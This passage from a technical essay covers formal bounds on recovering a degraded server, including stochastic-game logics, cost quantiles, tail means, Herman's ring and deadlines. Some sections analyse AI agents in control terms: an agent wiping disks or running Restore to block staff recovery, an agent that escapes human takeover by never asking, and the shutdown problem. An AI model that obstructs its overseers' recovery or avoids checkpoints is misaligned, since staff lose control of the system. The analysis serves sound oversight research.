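where P̄ is the average probability. If all the models agree, the penalty is zero. They prove that, under any policy, the penalised average model never overstates the chance of return. The calculation then has two ordinary steps: find the best return policy in the penalised model, and then find the outbound policy that explores most while keeping the estimated chance of return at δ or above. Linear programming can do both.

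For the software and disk faults, the penalty is 0.5 for every attempt at Rebuild. The penalised estimate of the chance of return solves x = 0.5 + 0.5x − 0.5, which gives x = 0. The true chance is 0.5, while the plain average gives 1. The penalised estimate is conservative, but useless in this case. Moldovan and Abbeel found that the penalty was twice as large as necessary in their terrain experiments. Halving it here would give exactly 0.5.

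Their main experiment simulated a rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. It had a rough map of the terrain from satellite data and could see the terrain more accurately from nearby. They measured how much the rover reduced the uncertainty (entropy) in its map.

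| Exploration policy | Reduction in map uncertainty |
|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety condition | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety condition soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious setting beat it. A condition based on the plain average model, also set at 0.98, did as badly as no condition. Guaranteed return (δ = 1) was impossible on this terrain.

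These results depend on the rover knowing much in advance. In *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) point out that Moldovan and Abbeel's method assumes a known rule linking what the robot can observe to how its actions turn out. The rover's rule is about slopes, and few operators have one as good for servers. Roderick and colleagues' agent learns how actions turn out, starting from a region already known to be safe. They count an action as safe only if some policy leads back to that region with probability one and without any dangerous step. This rules out what they call "safe islands", places that an agent can enter without harm but cannot safely leave.

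### The AI's own repairs

A bound for the policy that will actually run is useful because it predicts what will happen. If the AI agent is the one that will notice the fault and respond, the relevant number is its own success rate, which may be far below that of the best policy.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, measured the gap for computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through mouse and keyboard. They started with completed runs that succeeded on every replay. They then drove each run off course partway through and gave the agent a limited number of steps to get back. Afterward, they compared the screen with the original and replayed the rest of the successful run to see if the task still came out right. The replay catches hidden damage, such as a changed configuration file, that a screenshot would miss.

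Agents that carried on from the broken state seldom recovered. When Bang and colleagues used an explicit recovery policy that targeted a specific earlier state, success rose more than tenfold. So the agents had much of the ability but didn't use it unprompted. In the server example, the best policy could recover the server with probability 1 while the agent in charge hardly ever does. The operator may be able to fix this easily by handing over to an explicit recovery policy when something goes wrong. However, weak recovery attempts can make matters worse, and the operator needs to measure success rates again after every change of agent.

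To bound the AI's own repairs, someone also has to decide what the AI is allowed to use. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify the actions of AI agents by how far a named "principal" can reverse them. Exact restoration requires a full record of the previous state, a principal who can already write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. They applied the scheme to 536 software tools. One of the two researchers then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original labels, partly because of differing assumptions about who could perform the recovery.

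Their experiments also show that recovery can destroy someone else's work. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy brought back the original file but erased the colleague's edits. A bound that counts this as a return to the safe set defines that set from the agent's point of view.

### What the staff can do, whatever the AI does

If the AI agent is the reason the server is Degraded, a bound that relies on its help gives no assurance. The agent may have misunderstood its task, or an attacker may control it, and in either case we can't count on it to help with the recovery. A bound that holds for "some policy" has this weakness whenever the best policy uses something only the AI can reach. With a two-hour deadline, for example, two attempts at Restore would recover the server in time with probability 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.90 = 0.981, but the staff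 can't open the backups.

To exclude the AI's help, the model has to record who controls which choice. Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic verification of competitive stochastic systems*, do this with stochastic multi-player games. These are MDPs in which each state belongs to one player, who chooses the action there. Their logic, rPATL, adds a group of players to the PCTL operator:

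⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥p [F safe]

The formula holds when the group C has a single strategy that reaches the safe set with probability at least p, whatever strategies the other players use. If C contains every player, this means that some policy reaches the safe set with probability at least p. If C is empty, it means that every policy does.

To use it on the server, split Degraded into a state where the staff move and a state where the AI moves. The claim "the staff can recover even if the AI does not help" becomes

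⟨⟨staff⟩⟩ P≥0.75 [F≤8h safe].

Chen and colleagues' basic logic counts steps, but their extension limits the total of some quantity, such as hours. If the AI can only wait, and waiting takes no time, the formula is true, but it would be false with a threshold of 0.76 or a limit of two hours.

The probability of recovery that the staff can guarantee depends heavily on what the model lets the AI do. Suppose the staff move first, there is no deadline, and the AI can also run Restore on its turns. The worst it can do is run Restore between the staff's attempts at Rebuild, which lowers the guarantee from 1 to about 0.995. If the AI can also wipe the disk, the guarantee falls to 0.5, because the staff get only one attempt at Rebuild before the AI's turn. The guarantee returns to 1 if the staff can cut off the AI's access before its first move. An auditor checking an rPATL bound should therefore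 compare the AI's actions in the model with what its account can really do.

Chen and colleagues note that either the group can guarantee the bound or the remaining players have a strategy that keeps the probability below the threshold, but not both. A failed check therefore points to a way the AI could block the staff. Chen and colleagues also allow a formula with an unnamed group and a price limit, which could be used to find how many engineers must be on call for the server to meet its bound.

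Checking these formulas is harder than checking an MDP, and whether it can be done in polynomial time is a long-standing open problem. In practice, Chen and colleagues' program checked a model with more than six million states in about eighteen minutes. The model represented households sharing a local electricity supply, and the check found that they had a strong incentive to depart from the agreed algorithm. A check that assumed everyone would follow the algorithm could not have found this. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) uses rPATL to state properties of world models with several players.

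Taking turns is a simplification, because an AI agent doesn't wait while the staff think. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extends rPATL to games in which players choose at the same time. Staff have much less control in *The Oversight Game* (2025), where an AI agent chooses at each step whether to act or to ask, and a human overseer can take over only when it asks, because people cannot watch every decision. In a model like this, the agent can leave the staff with no moves by never asking, so they can guarantee only what the agent's worst policy would give anyway.

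The weight of the objection depends on how hard it is to stop a faulty AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, contends that arguments that malfunctioning agents are hard to shut down need substantial extra assumptions and evidence before they support fears of an existential catastrophe. He also objects that proposed technical solutions greatly reduce performance. If he is right, an operator of an ordinary server can often assume that the staff will get their turn. But switching the agent off doesn't repair the server, and Rebuild is still the only action the staff can take.

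Some faults, such as disk failures, don't come from the AI, and refusing to count its help in recovering from them makes the bound needlessly pessimistic. An operator can reasonably state two bounds, one for recovery with everyone helping and one for the staff alone, and treat the second as the minimum. In the server example, the bound at two hours is 0.981 with everyone helping and 0 for the staff alone. Giving the staff their own access to the backups closes this gap.

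### What would have happened otherwise

Some authors will want the bound to cover only states that the AI caused, since nobody blames it for a failed disk. Finding those states requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti (2025), in *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes*, extend PCTL's richer relative PCTL* with operators for this and call the result PCFTL. Its basic formula is

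I@t. P≥p [F safe],

where I is a change of policy. It means that if the change had happened t steps ago, the system would have had a probability of at least p of reaching the safe set from that point. With t = 0 the formula is about switching policy now. With t > 0 it is a counterfactual, and the calculation keeps the luck that produced the observed events as far as they reveal it. A further operator, Δ, gives the difference in probability between two such changes.

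Suppose the AI agent finds the server Degraded and chooses Restore, and the server is Lost. Before the attempt, switching from always Restore to always Rebuild would have raised the chance of return from 0.989 to 1, an effect of 0.011. After the loss, the counterfactual comparison gives an effect of 1, because Rebuild would have left the server Normal or Degraded, and either way it would have come back eventually. Someone writing a bound in advance needs the first figure, while an investigator asking whether choosing Restore caused the loss needs the second.

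Attribution is harder when the outcome might have happened anyway. Suppose a server degrades with probability 0.01 if the agent changes it, and with probability 0.004 over the same period if left alone. If the agent makes a change and the server degrades, we can conclude from these probabilities only that the chance it would have degraded anyway is between 0 and 0.4. The chance is 0.4 if every background fault would have struck regardless of the change, and 0 if the agent's changes clear background faults and introduce new ones.

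Kazemi and colleagues settle this by assuming that chance follows the Gumbel-max model, in which an observed outcome stays the same unless the change of policy makes some other outcome relatively more likely. With only two outcomes, this property fixes the answer at 0.4, so the agent's change made the difference with probability 0.6. With more outcomes, other models with the same property can give different answers. A claim that the AI caused a state with some probability should therefore include the causal assumption behind it.

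PCFTL also compares only policies that the user names. The published tests use small grid worlds, and the simulation method works only for formulas with a time limit and no nested causal operators. In one test, delaying the switch to a better policy by a single step led to more failures. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) presents a logic that can compare all strategies across separate runs of a game. It can express, for example, that the staff have a strategy at least as good as any alternative, whatever the AI does. No algorithm can check every formula in this logic, but checking becomes possible if the strategies have limited memory.

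The result of a causal comparison can also depend on the baseline. An agent that degrades the server in 1% of changes looks harmful compared with leaving the server alone, but helpful compared with an administrator who degrades it in 2%. If the administrator is the baseline, a bound that covers only the harm the agent adds would exclude every fault it causes. The server's users need it restored no matter who broke it, so attribution is better suited to deciding who is responsible for a fault than to deciding which faults the recovery bound covers.

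## Bounding the average and the worst-case cost of recovery

From the Degraded state, staff who always choose Rebuild restore the server with probability one. To decide how many engineers to employ, the operator also needs to know how many hours the repairs will take. An expected-cost bound, such as E≤8 [F safe], limits the average to eight hours.

### Expected cost as a shortest path

Let h be the expected hours of repair from Degraded under the policy that always chooses Rebuild. The first attempt takes four hours, and with probability 0.5 it leaves the server Degraded, with another h hours to go on average. So h = 4 + 0.5h, which gives h = 8.

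With a choice of repairs, finding the policy with the lowest expected cost is a *stochastic shortest path* problem. In the ordinary shortest path problem, a traveller picks a road at each junction and wants the shortest route to a destination. In the stochastic version, the traveller's choice only sets the probabilities of arriving at various junctions. Eaton and Zadeh first studied it as a problem of pursuit, in which someone tries to intercept a randomly moving target as soon as possible. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, gave it its present name and worked out when the following equation solves it. For every state outside the safe set,

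x(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) ],

where c(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, and x is 0 in the safe set. They call a policy *proper* if it reaches the destination with probability one from every state. Their result needs at least one proper policy, and every other policy must have infinite cost from some state. The equation then has exactly one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

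The server doesn't meet these conditions, since no policy gets back from Lost. A modeller who measures cost in hours of repair might naturally assign zero cost to time spent in Lost, where nobody is repairing anything. The equation for Restore is then x = 1 + 0.09x + 0.01 × 0, so x ≈ 1.1 hours, and a program that solves it will choose Restore over Rebuild because it treats a destroyed server as a finished job. To avoid this, the modeller can first use the deletion method for almost-sure return to remove every action that risks a loss, and then minimise the cost over the remaining actions. For the server, only Rebuild remains, at 8 hours.

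### Averages when some recoveries never finish

The usual convention, which assigns an infinite cost to any sequence of events that never reaches the target, also avoids the mistake. As defined in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017), the expected cost is then infinite whenever the probability of return is below one. Under always Restore, 98.9% of recoveries succeed and take 1.1 hours on average, but one in 91 ends in Lost, so the expected cost is infinite.

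The infinite cost correctly reflects the risk of permanent loss, but it doesn't help compare policies, because Restore would have the same infinite cost if it destroyed the server only once in a billion attempts. Nearly every physical system has some small chance of permanent loss, so E≤c [F safe] would nearly always be false, whatever the value of c.

Conditioning on success avoids this by averaging only over successful recoveries, which gives 1.1 hours for always Restore. But a policy can lower this average by abandoning its slow recoveries. Suppose the operator tries Restore once and scraps the server if it isn't back to Normal. Every successful recovery then takes exactly one hour. No policy can have a lower conditional average, yet this one loses one server in ten. Haase and Kiefer (2014) point out in *The Odds of Staying on Budget* that a policy chosen to minimize this average may avoid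 reaching the target once its costs have grown too high.

Baier and colleagues instead study the policy with the *highest* conditional average, which is needed for a bound that holds under every policy. Their example, put in terms of repairs, shows why this is hard. Half of all faults are in the disk, and fixing them takes r hours and always works. The rest are in the software, where the operator can either fix the fault at once or wait an hour first, and each hour's wait has a 50% chance of losing the system for good. The highest conditional average comes from waiting exactly r + 2 times before fixing the fault. The worst way to handle a software fault therefore depends on how long a disk fault takes to fix, even though the operator already knows that the disk is fine. Without the disk faults, the conditional average has no upper limit, because an operator who always waits n times averages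 n hours over the systems that survive.

Deciding whether the highest conditional average exceeds a given limit is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Baier and colleagues' algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The calculation is easy for one fixed policy.

A conditional average is therefore useful only with the probability of return. For example, a sensible bound requires that the server return with probability at least 0.98 and take at most 1.2 hours on average when it does. Always Restore meets this bound, but scrapping servers after one attempt does not.

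Assigning a finite cost to loss also avoids the infinite average. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives the example of someone who might miss a concert in another city. The worst outcome costs the price of the ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection may be the right choice. If losing the server counts as D hours of repair, the expected cost of always choosing Restore is (1 + 0.01D) / 0.91 hours. This equals Rebuild's 8 hours when D is 628, or about 26 days of continuous work. An operator who could replace the server and its data for less than that would do better on average with Restore.

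If the penalty D for losing the server is too low, the calculation can favour destroying it. Suppose D is 5 hours and the only available repair is Rebuild. Degraded then has a cost of 8 hours and Lost a cost of 5, so Lost is the better state. Kolobov and colleagues deal with this by letting the agent accept the penalty D and give up whenever the expected cost of continuing reaches D. That suits the concert-goer, but in a recoverability bound it would let an operator write off a server that is certain to recover. D should therefore exceed the expected cost of recovery from every state that isn't lost.

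When nobody will put a finite cost on a loss, such as a death on an Everest expedition, Kolobov and colleagues first find the policies with the highest probability of success, then choose the one among them with the lowest cost. This selects Rebuild, and would do so even if Restore's risk were one in a billion. They also show that a large enough finite penalty for failure leads to the same choice. For the server, any penalty above 628 hours is enough. Dai counts resets instead of hours. The agent can choose to reset, for example by installing a replacement server, and the number of resets it uses measures how safely it learns.

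### An infinite average without any failures

The average can be infinite even when every recovery succeeds. The support team's backlog, in the version where it is equally likely to grow or shrink by one ticket each hour, empties with probability one. Let m be the expected number of hours to get the backlog down by one ticket. After the first hour it has either shrunk, and the job is done, or grown, and the team now has to clear two tickets, which takes 2m on average. So

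m = 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2m = 1 + m,

and no finite number satisfies this. Starting from one ticket, half of all backlogs clear within an hour, but about 8% last longer than 100 hours and about 0.8% last longer than 10,000.

In a model with finitely many states, the average recovery time is finite if the policy depends only on the present state and return is almost sure from every state, because the chance that the system has not yet returned shrinks geometrically. But the average may depend mostly on the size limit the modeller chose. If the team turns tickets away once it has N of them, clearing a single ticket takes 2N hours on average, which is 2,000 hours with a limit of 1,000 tickets and two million hours with a limit of a million.

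Policies with memory can make the average recovery time infinite even for the three-state server. Programs commonly retry a failed operation after a pause, and double the pause after each failure. Suppose the operator does this with Rebuild, waiting one hour after the first failure, two after the second and four after the third. Return is still almost sure. The nth pause lasts 2ⁿ⁻¹ hours and happens with probability 0.5ⁿ, so each possible pause adds half an hour to the average. The number of pauses has no upper limit, so these half hours add up to infinity. Capping the length of the pause makes the average finite.

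### Quantiles and budgets

A *cost quantile* is the smallest budget that is enough with at least a given probability. Ummels and Baier (2013) studied cost quantiles in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* after operating-systems colleagues told them this was the natural question to ask, for instance how much energy a machine needs to finish its tasks with probability above 0.98. For Rebuild, the probability of return within n attempts is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 0.9375 for four attempts and 0.969 for five, so the 95th percentile is five attempts, or 20 hours.

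Haase and Kiefer ask whether some policy stays within a given budget with a given probability. For Rebuild, a budget of 12 hours is enough with probability 0.875. They observe that the policy with the lowest average cost may be the wrong one for this purpose, since someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for a bus that is faster on average. A program that can answer the budget question can also find a quantile by trying different budgets, and Haase and Kiefer give a formula for a budget that is always sufficient, which sets an upper limit for the search. For Rebuild at 95%, the formula gives about 100 hours, five times the true quantile.

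Answering either question is harder than computing an average, because the best action can depend on how much of the budget is left. The program has to keep a separate copy of each state for every possible total spent so far. A budget of 20 hours needs 21 copies of each state, but a budget of a million euros, counted in cents, needs about a hundred million. Haase and Kiefer prove that the problem for MDPs is EXP-complete, so every algorithm for it needs exponential time on some models. For a fixed policy, polynomial memory is enough. Ummels and Baier found a fast algorithm for the special case in which the required probability is exactly 0 or 1.

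A quantile can stay finite even when some recoveries fail, which is convenient but can hide permanent losses. Always Restore succeeds within one hour with probability 0.90 and within two hours with probability 0.981, so its 95th percentile is two hours, a tenth of Rebuild's. The permanent losses don't affect this figure because they all fall within the worst 5%. The 99th percentile is infinite, since only 98.9% of Always Restore's recoveries ever finish. Anyone checking a claimed quantile should find out who chose the percentage and whether they had already seen the results.

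### The mean of the worst cases

The *tail mean*, also known as conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst given fraction of cases. For Rebuild, 3.125% of recoveries take more than 20 hours. They take 28 hours on average, since a server that is still Degraded after 20 hours has another 8 to go. To make up the worst 5%, we add 1.875% from the recoveries that take exactly 20 hours:

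(0.03125 × 28 + 0.01875 × 20) / 0.05 = 25 hours.

*Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) gives a shorter formula for the tail mean, n + E/t, where n is the quantile, t is the tail fraction, and E is the expected cost remaining after n, counting finished recoveries as zero. For Rebuild this is 20 + (0.03125 × 8) / 0.05, which is again 25.

| Repair policy | Probability of return | Mean hours | Mean hours if it returns | 95th percentile | Mean of worst 5% |
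|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore once, then scrap | 0.90 | infinite | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Always Restore | 0.989 | infinite | 1.1 | 2 | infinite |
| Restore once, then always Rebuild | 0.99 | infinite | 1.7 | 9 | infinite |
| Always Rebuild | 1 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 25 |

The tail mean becomes more informative once loss is assigned a price. At a price of 628 hours, always Restore and always Rebuild both cost 8 hours on average, but the mean of the worst 5% is 140 hours for Restore and 25 for Rebuild. The two tail means are equal at a price of only about 105 hours, so an operator who cares about bad cases should stop using Restore at a much lower price than one who cares about the average.

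Finding the policy with the lowest tail mean is hard because the right action depends on how the recovery compares with all the others. If it has already taken longer than the quantile, it is certain to be among the worst cases, so the operator should minimise the expected hours left. If it is close to the quantile, a safer but slower repair may be better. Remembering the total cost so far is always enough to choose the best action, but Meggendorfer gives an example in which the best policy needs exponential memory to do this. Choosing the policy with the lowest quantile first doesn't help, since the remaining recoveries can then be arbitrarily slow.

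Both of Meggendorfer's algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, but one does well in practice. On an ordinary desktop computer, it found the lowest 10% tail mean for a 138,130-state model of the FireWire connection protocol in 3 seconds, the same time it took to compute the plain average. For a 12,796-state model of a robot crossing a grid, it took 221 seconds, compared with 15 for the average. The other algorithm, based on linear programming, ran out of memory on the FireWire model.

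A bound can measure how good the final state is and ignore the resources used to reach it. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) gives each target state a value and computes the tail mean of the value reached. This takes polynomial time when each state has one value and is NP-hard when each has several, such as money and data. If a Normal server is worth 1 and a Lost one 0, the worst 5% of recoveries are worth 0.78 on average under always Restore and 1 under always Rebuild. Both figures are finite, and computing them doesn't require converting a loss into hours.

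### Recent work on risk-averse objectives

The averages above have one equation per state, while quantiles and tail means need the extra copies. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) recalls that, among the usual ways of measuring risk, only the *entropic risk measure* has an equation of the simple kind. For a cost X it is

(1/β) · ln E[e^(βX)],

where a larger β puts more weight on high costs. For Rebuild, let y be the average of e^(βX). Then y = e^(4β) · (0.5 + 0.5y). With β = 0.1 this gives an entropic risk of about 10.8 hours. The price is that nobody has an intuition for β. From β = 0.173 upwards the risk is infinite, even though Rebuild always works in the end. The same paper notes that practitioners often prefer quantiles and tail means anyway.

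The bound also depends on whether the tail mean is applied once, to the total cost, or again at each step. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) warns against confusing the two because their names are similar. For Rebuild, the 5% tail mean is 25 hours when applied to the total but infinite when applied at each step, because the worst 5% of every attempt consists entirely of failures. An auditor who sees "CVaR" in a claimed bound should ask which of the two the program computed.

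*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a link between risk and mistaken probabilities. Many risk measures, including the tail mean, equal the worst average over a set of alternative probability distributions. For the 5% tail mean, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the model does. If the operator's estimates of how long Rebuild takes are wrong by no more than that factor, the true average is still at most 25 hours. The factor applies to whole recoveries, so a small error in each attempt's success rate can compound over many attempts and exceed it.

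When a model is too big to solve, an engineer can estimate quantiles and tail means of the recovery cost from simulations. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) does this with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in the whole estimated distribution. The 26,500 simulations that estimate one probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence are therefore enough to estimate the probability of staying within every possible cost limit, with the same accuracy and confidence. With that confidence, the true 95th percentile lies between the 94th and 96th percentiles of the simulated costs. Bounding a tail mean also requires an upper limit on the cost, because the simulations may have missed a rare recovery with a very high cost.

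### Herman's ring: a worst-case average with a proof

It took researchers 25 years to find the exact worst-case average cost of one well-known recovery procedure. The procedure is a protocol Ted Herman published in 1990 for N computers in a ring, which take turns using a shared resource by passing a token. There should be exactly one token, but a fault can create extra ones, which the protocol has to remove without outside help.

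Each computer stores one bit and has a token if its bit equals its neighbour's. At each step, every computer with a token tosses a coin to decide whether to keep it or pass it on. If two tokens end up at the same computer, both vanish. In Herman's version N is odd, which makes the number of tokens odd, so the last one never vanishes. The safe set consists of the states with one token, and the ring reaches it with probability one. The question is how many steps this takes on average from the worst starting state.

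Herman showed that the average recovery time grows no faster than N² log N, and others improved the bound to a multiple of N². In 2005, McIver and Morgan's *An elementary proof that Herman's Ring is Θ(N²)* showed that three tokens with gaps a, b and c between them take exactly 4abc/N steps on average. This is because one step of random moves reduces abc by an average of N/4, so 4abc/N falls by an average of exactly 1 per step and reaches zero when two tokens meet. The average is largest, at 4N²/27, when the gaps are equal. McIver and Morgan conjectured that no starting state with any number of tokens is worse, which is surprising because a ring with more tokens has more of them to remove.

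Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2012), in *Probabilistic Verification of Herman's Self-Stabilisation Algorithm*, used PRISM to test the conjecture on every starting state of every odd ring up to N = 21, and it held every time. The largest model had about two million states and ten billion transitions. For N = 9, the formula gives 12 steps and PRISM gave 11.99997, presumably because its iterative solver stopped slightly early. The worst average on that ring was 10.5 steps starting with five tokens and 8.9 starting with nine. The best upper bound proven at the time, about 0.64N² in *On Stabilization in Herman's Algorithm* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2011), gives 52 steps for the same ring.

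In *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture*, Bruna, Grigore and colleagues (2015) proved that the expected recovery time is at most 4N²/27 for every N, which checking rings one at a time could never establish. Another team proved this independently. Bruna and colleagues used a supermartingale, here a nonnegative function V of the state that falls by at least 1 per step on average until the ring recovers. The expected recovery time from any state is therefore at most the value of V there. Earlier researchers had used a function that falls by 1 per step with three tokens but faster with more, so it overestimated the recovery time. Bruna and colleagues subtracted a correction that removes the excess, and proved that the new function never exceeds 4N²/27.

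The same technique makes it easy to check a claimed average for any model. For the server under Rebuild, set V(Normal) = 0 and V(Degraded) = 8. Each attempt takes 4 hours and reduces V from 8 to 4 on average, so recovery takes at most 8 hours on average. A reviewer only has to check one inequality per state and doesn't need to trust the program that found V. Always Restore fails the check as long as the model counts time spent in Lost, because V would have to keep falling there, and a finite V can't fall while the server stays in the same state.

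Kiefer and colleagues proved that if a fault corrupts only a fixed number of bits, the recovery time grows in proportion to N instead of N². Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker found that in larger rings a biased coin can shorten the worst average recovery time, and that with a biased coin three evenly spaced tokens are not always the worst start. The worst start can also differ between similar protocols. In PRISM's tests of a ring protocol by Israeli and Jalfon, the slowest start was the one in which every computer had a token.

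### When the average is enough

Suppose a company has thousands of servers and carries out 400 independent Rebuilds a year. The total averages 3,200 hours with a standard deviation of about 113, so in most years it will be within 7% of the average. A bound on the mean is therefore all the company needs to plan how many engineers to employ.

This requires independence. If one faulty software update degrades all 400 servers at once, and the same installer either works on all of them or on none, the total has a 1 in 16 chance of exceeding 6,400 hours. Averaging over servers then gives no protection, nor does it protect a system that runs only once, such as Meggendorfer's examples of a Mars rover and a retirement savings plan.

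Even with independent recoveries, the mean is the wrong measure if harm grows faster than cost. A hospital might cope with five four-hour outages by using paper records, but not with one twenty-hour outage. For a single server in that hospital, the 95th percentile of 20 hours and the tail mean of 25 hours are more useful than the mean of 8 hours. I would choose the tail mean for the bound, because an operator can lower a percentile through changes that make the worst cases worse.

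A bound on the mean recovery time also limits the chance of a long recovery if it holds from every state the system might be in during recovery. In Herman's ring with nine computers, the mean from any state is at most 12 steps, so the chance of needing more than 24 is at most a half. If the ring is still faulty after 24 steps, the mean remaining time is again at most 12, so the chance of needing more than 48 is at most a quarter. By the same reasoning, the chance of needing more than 120 is at most one in 32. This argument relies on the model being right about slow recoveries, which engineers have seen least often, so the operator should compare the model with the recorded lengths of real outages.

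## Setting a deadline for recovery

Staff who always choose Rebuild get the server back with probability one, in eight hours on average. A shop owner can't tell from either figure whether the website will be working by tomorrow morning. Setting a deadline addresses this by bounding the probability that the server is back by a given time. IT departments set such a target, called the recovery time objective, for each service. Restore takes one hour and Rebuild four, so the probability of recovering in time depends on how many attempts fit before the deadline.

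| Deadline | Always Restore | Always Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.981 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 0.989 | 0.75 |
| 24 hours | 0.989 | 0.984 |
| 28 hours | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| none | 0.989 | 1 |

Six Rebuild attempts fit within 24 hours, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.984. Rebuild becomes more likely than Restore to succeed by the deadline only when the deadline reaches 28 hours.

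### Claims that evidence can refute

A deadline also turns eventual return into a safety property, meaning that any violation can be detected within a finite time. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) extends the distinction between safety and liveness to bounds on probabilities. It considers the tree of possible events in the first n steps, with the probability of each branch. A bound is a safety property if every violation is already evident in some tree of finite depth, and a liveness property if every finite tree can be extended in a way that satisfies the bound.

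P≥0.95 [F safe] is a liveness property, so the first n steps alone can never show that it fails, because every branch could still reach a safe state later. If recovery has a deadline of n steps, the tree of depth n is enough to decide whether the property holds.

Some recovery bounds are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, P≥0.99 [not Lost U safe] requires the server to return without first being Lost, with probability at least 0.99. Katoen and colleagues prove that every such bound is equivalent to the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Here the safety property limits the probability that the server is Lost before it returns to 0.01, and a server that stays Degraded forever doesn't violate it. Under always Restore, the probability of being Lost is 0.01 after one attempt and 0.0109 after two, so a tree of two attempts refutes the bound. P≥0.99 [F safe]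 is also false under always Restore, but the same tree refutes it only if we already know that the server can't leave Lost, so it helps to name the lost states in the formula.

A requirement that the probability of loss be at most 0.01 is a safety property, but a requirement that it be less than 0.01 is not, because in some models the probability climbs towards exactly 0.01 without reaching it in any finite number of steps.

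Statistical model checking estimates probabilities by simulation, and Katoen and colleagues note that similar reasoning restricts it to safety properties. A simulated recovery has to stop at some point, and a deadline is a principled way to choose when.

The tree contains every possible history, but an operator sees only one history per outage. A single late recovery therefore doesn't refute a bound of 0.95. Four late recoveries out of twenty would be strong evidence against it, since a system that met the bound would have four or more at most 1.6% of the time.

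### Deadlines in continuous time

Real repairs can take any length of time, not just a whole number of steps. A *continuous-time Markov chain* models this by giving each transition a rate instead of a probability. If a single transition leads out of a state, at rate r per hour, it happens within t hours with probability 1 − e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/r hours. If several transitions lead out, the first to occur determines the next state, and each has a probability of occurring first that is proportional to its rate.

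A repair with a mean of 8 hours has a rate of 1/8 per hour. It meets a 24-hour deadline with probability

1 − e^(−24/8) = 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 0.950.

The usual language for such bounds is *continuous stochastic logic* (CSL), which resembles PCTL but measures time limits in real time instead of steps. Christel Baier and three colleagues gave the standard methods for checking it in *Model-checking algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains* (2003). To check a 24-hour deadline, a program first removes every transition out of the safe set, so a system that reaches the set by hour 24 is still there at hour 24. The program then calculates the probability of being in the safe set at that time, which is routine. Baier and colleagues also prove that merging states that behave alike does not change whether any CSL formula is true. For ten identical servers, each either working or broken, merging cuts 1,024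 states to 11, because only the number of broken servers matters.

CSL also has an operator S for the long-run share of time spent in a set of states, which for a server is its availability. Availability can't replace a deadline because it doesn't limit how long each outage lasts. The formula S≥0.99 [safe] holds both for a server that fails every hundred hours and takes one hour to fix and for one that is down for ten straight days in every thousand.

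Lucia Cloth and Boudewijn Haverkort used CSL to describe recovery from disasters and attacks in *Model checking for survivability* (2005), with the Google file system as their example. Cloth's *Model Checking Survivability* defines survivability as the ability to keep essential services running during an attack or failure and to recover full service in a timely manner. This suggests one deadline for essential service and another for full service. An operator might want a crashed server running again, even if badly, within one hour with probability 0.99, and back to Normal within 24 hours with probability 0.95.

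Cloth warns that if disasters strike at random in the model and the modeller checks the deadline from the normal state, most of the probability comes from histories in which no disaster occurred. If the model instead starts just after a disaster and contains no others, it can't represent a second disaster during the repair.

*Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) covers both points in one formula. It concerns programmable chips in spacecraft, where radiation can flip stored bits:

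failure ⇒ P≥0.95 [¬fail U≤200 up].

After a failure, the system must recover within 200 hours without failing again, with probability at least 0.95. Because of the condition before the arrow, histories without a failure don't count towards the 0.95.

### What the exponential distribution hides

A continuous-time Markov chain assumes that the time until each transition follows an exponential distribution. The following repairs all take 8 hours on average, but their probabilities of meeting a deadline are very different.

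| Repair with a mean of 8 hours | Done within 2 hours | Done within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.221 | 0.950 |
| Four exponential stages of 2 hours each | 0.019 | 0.998 |
| Always Rebuild | 0 | 0.984 |
| 2 hours in nine cases out of ten, otherwise 62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

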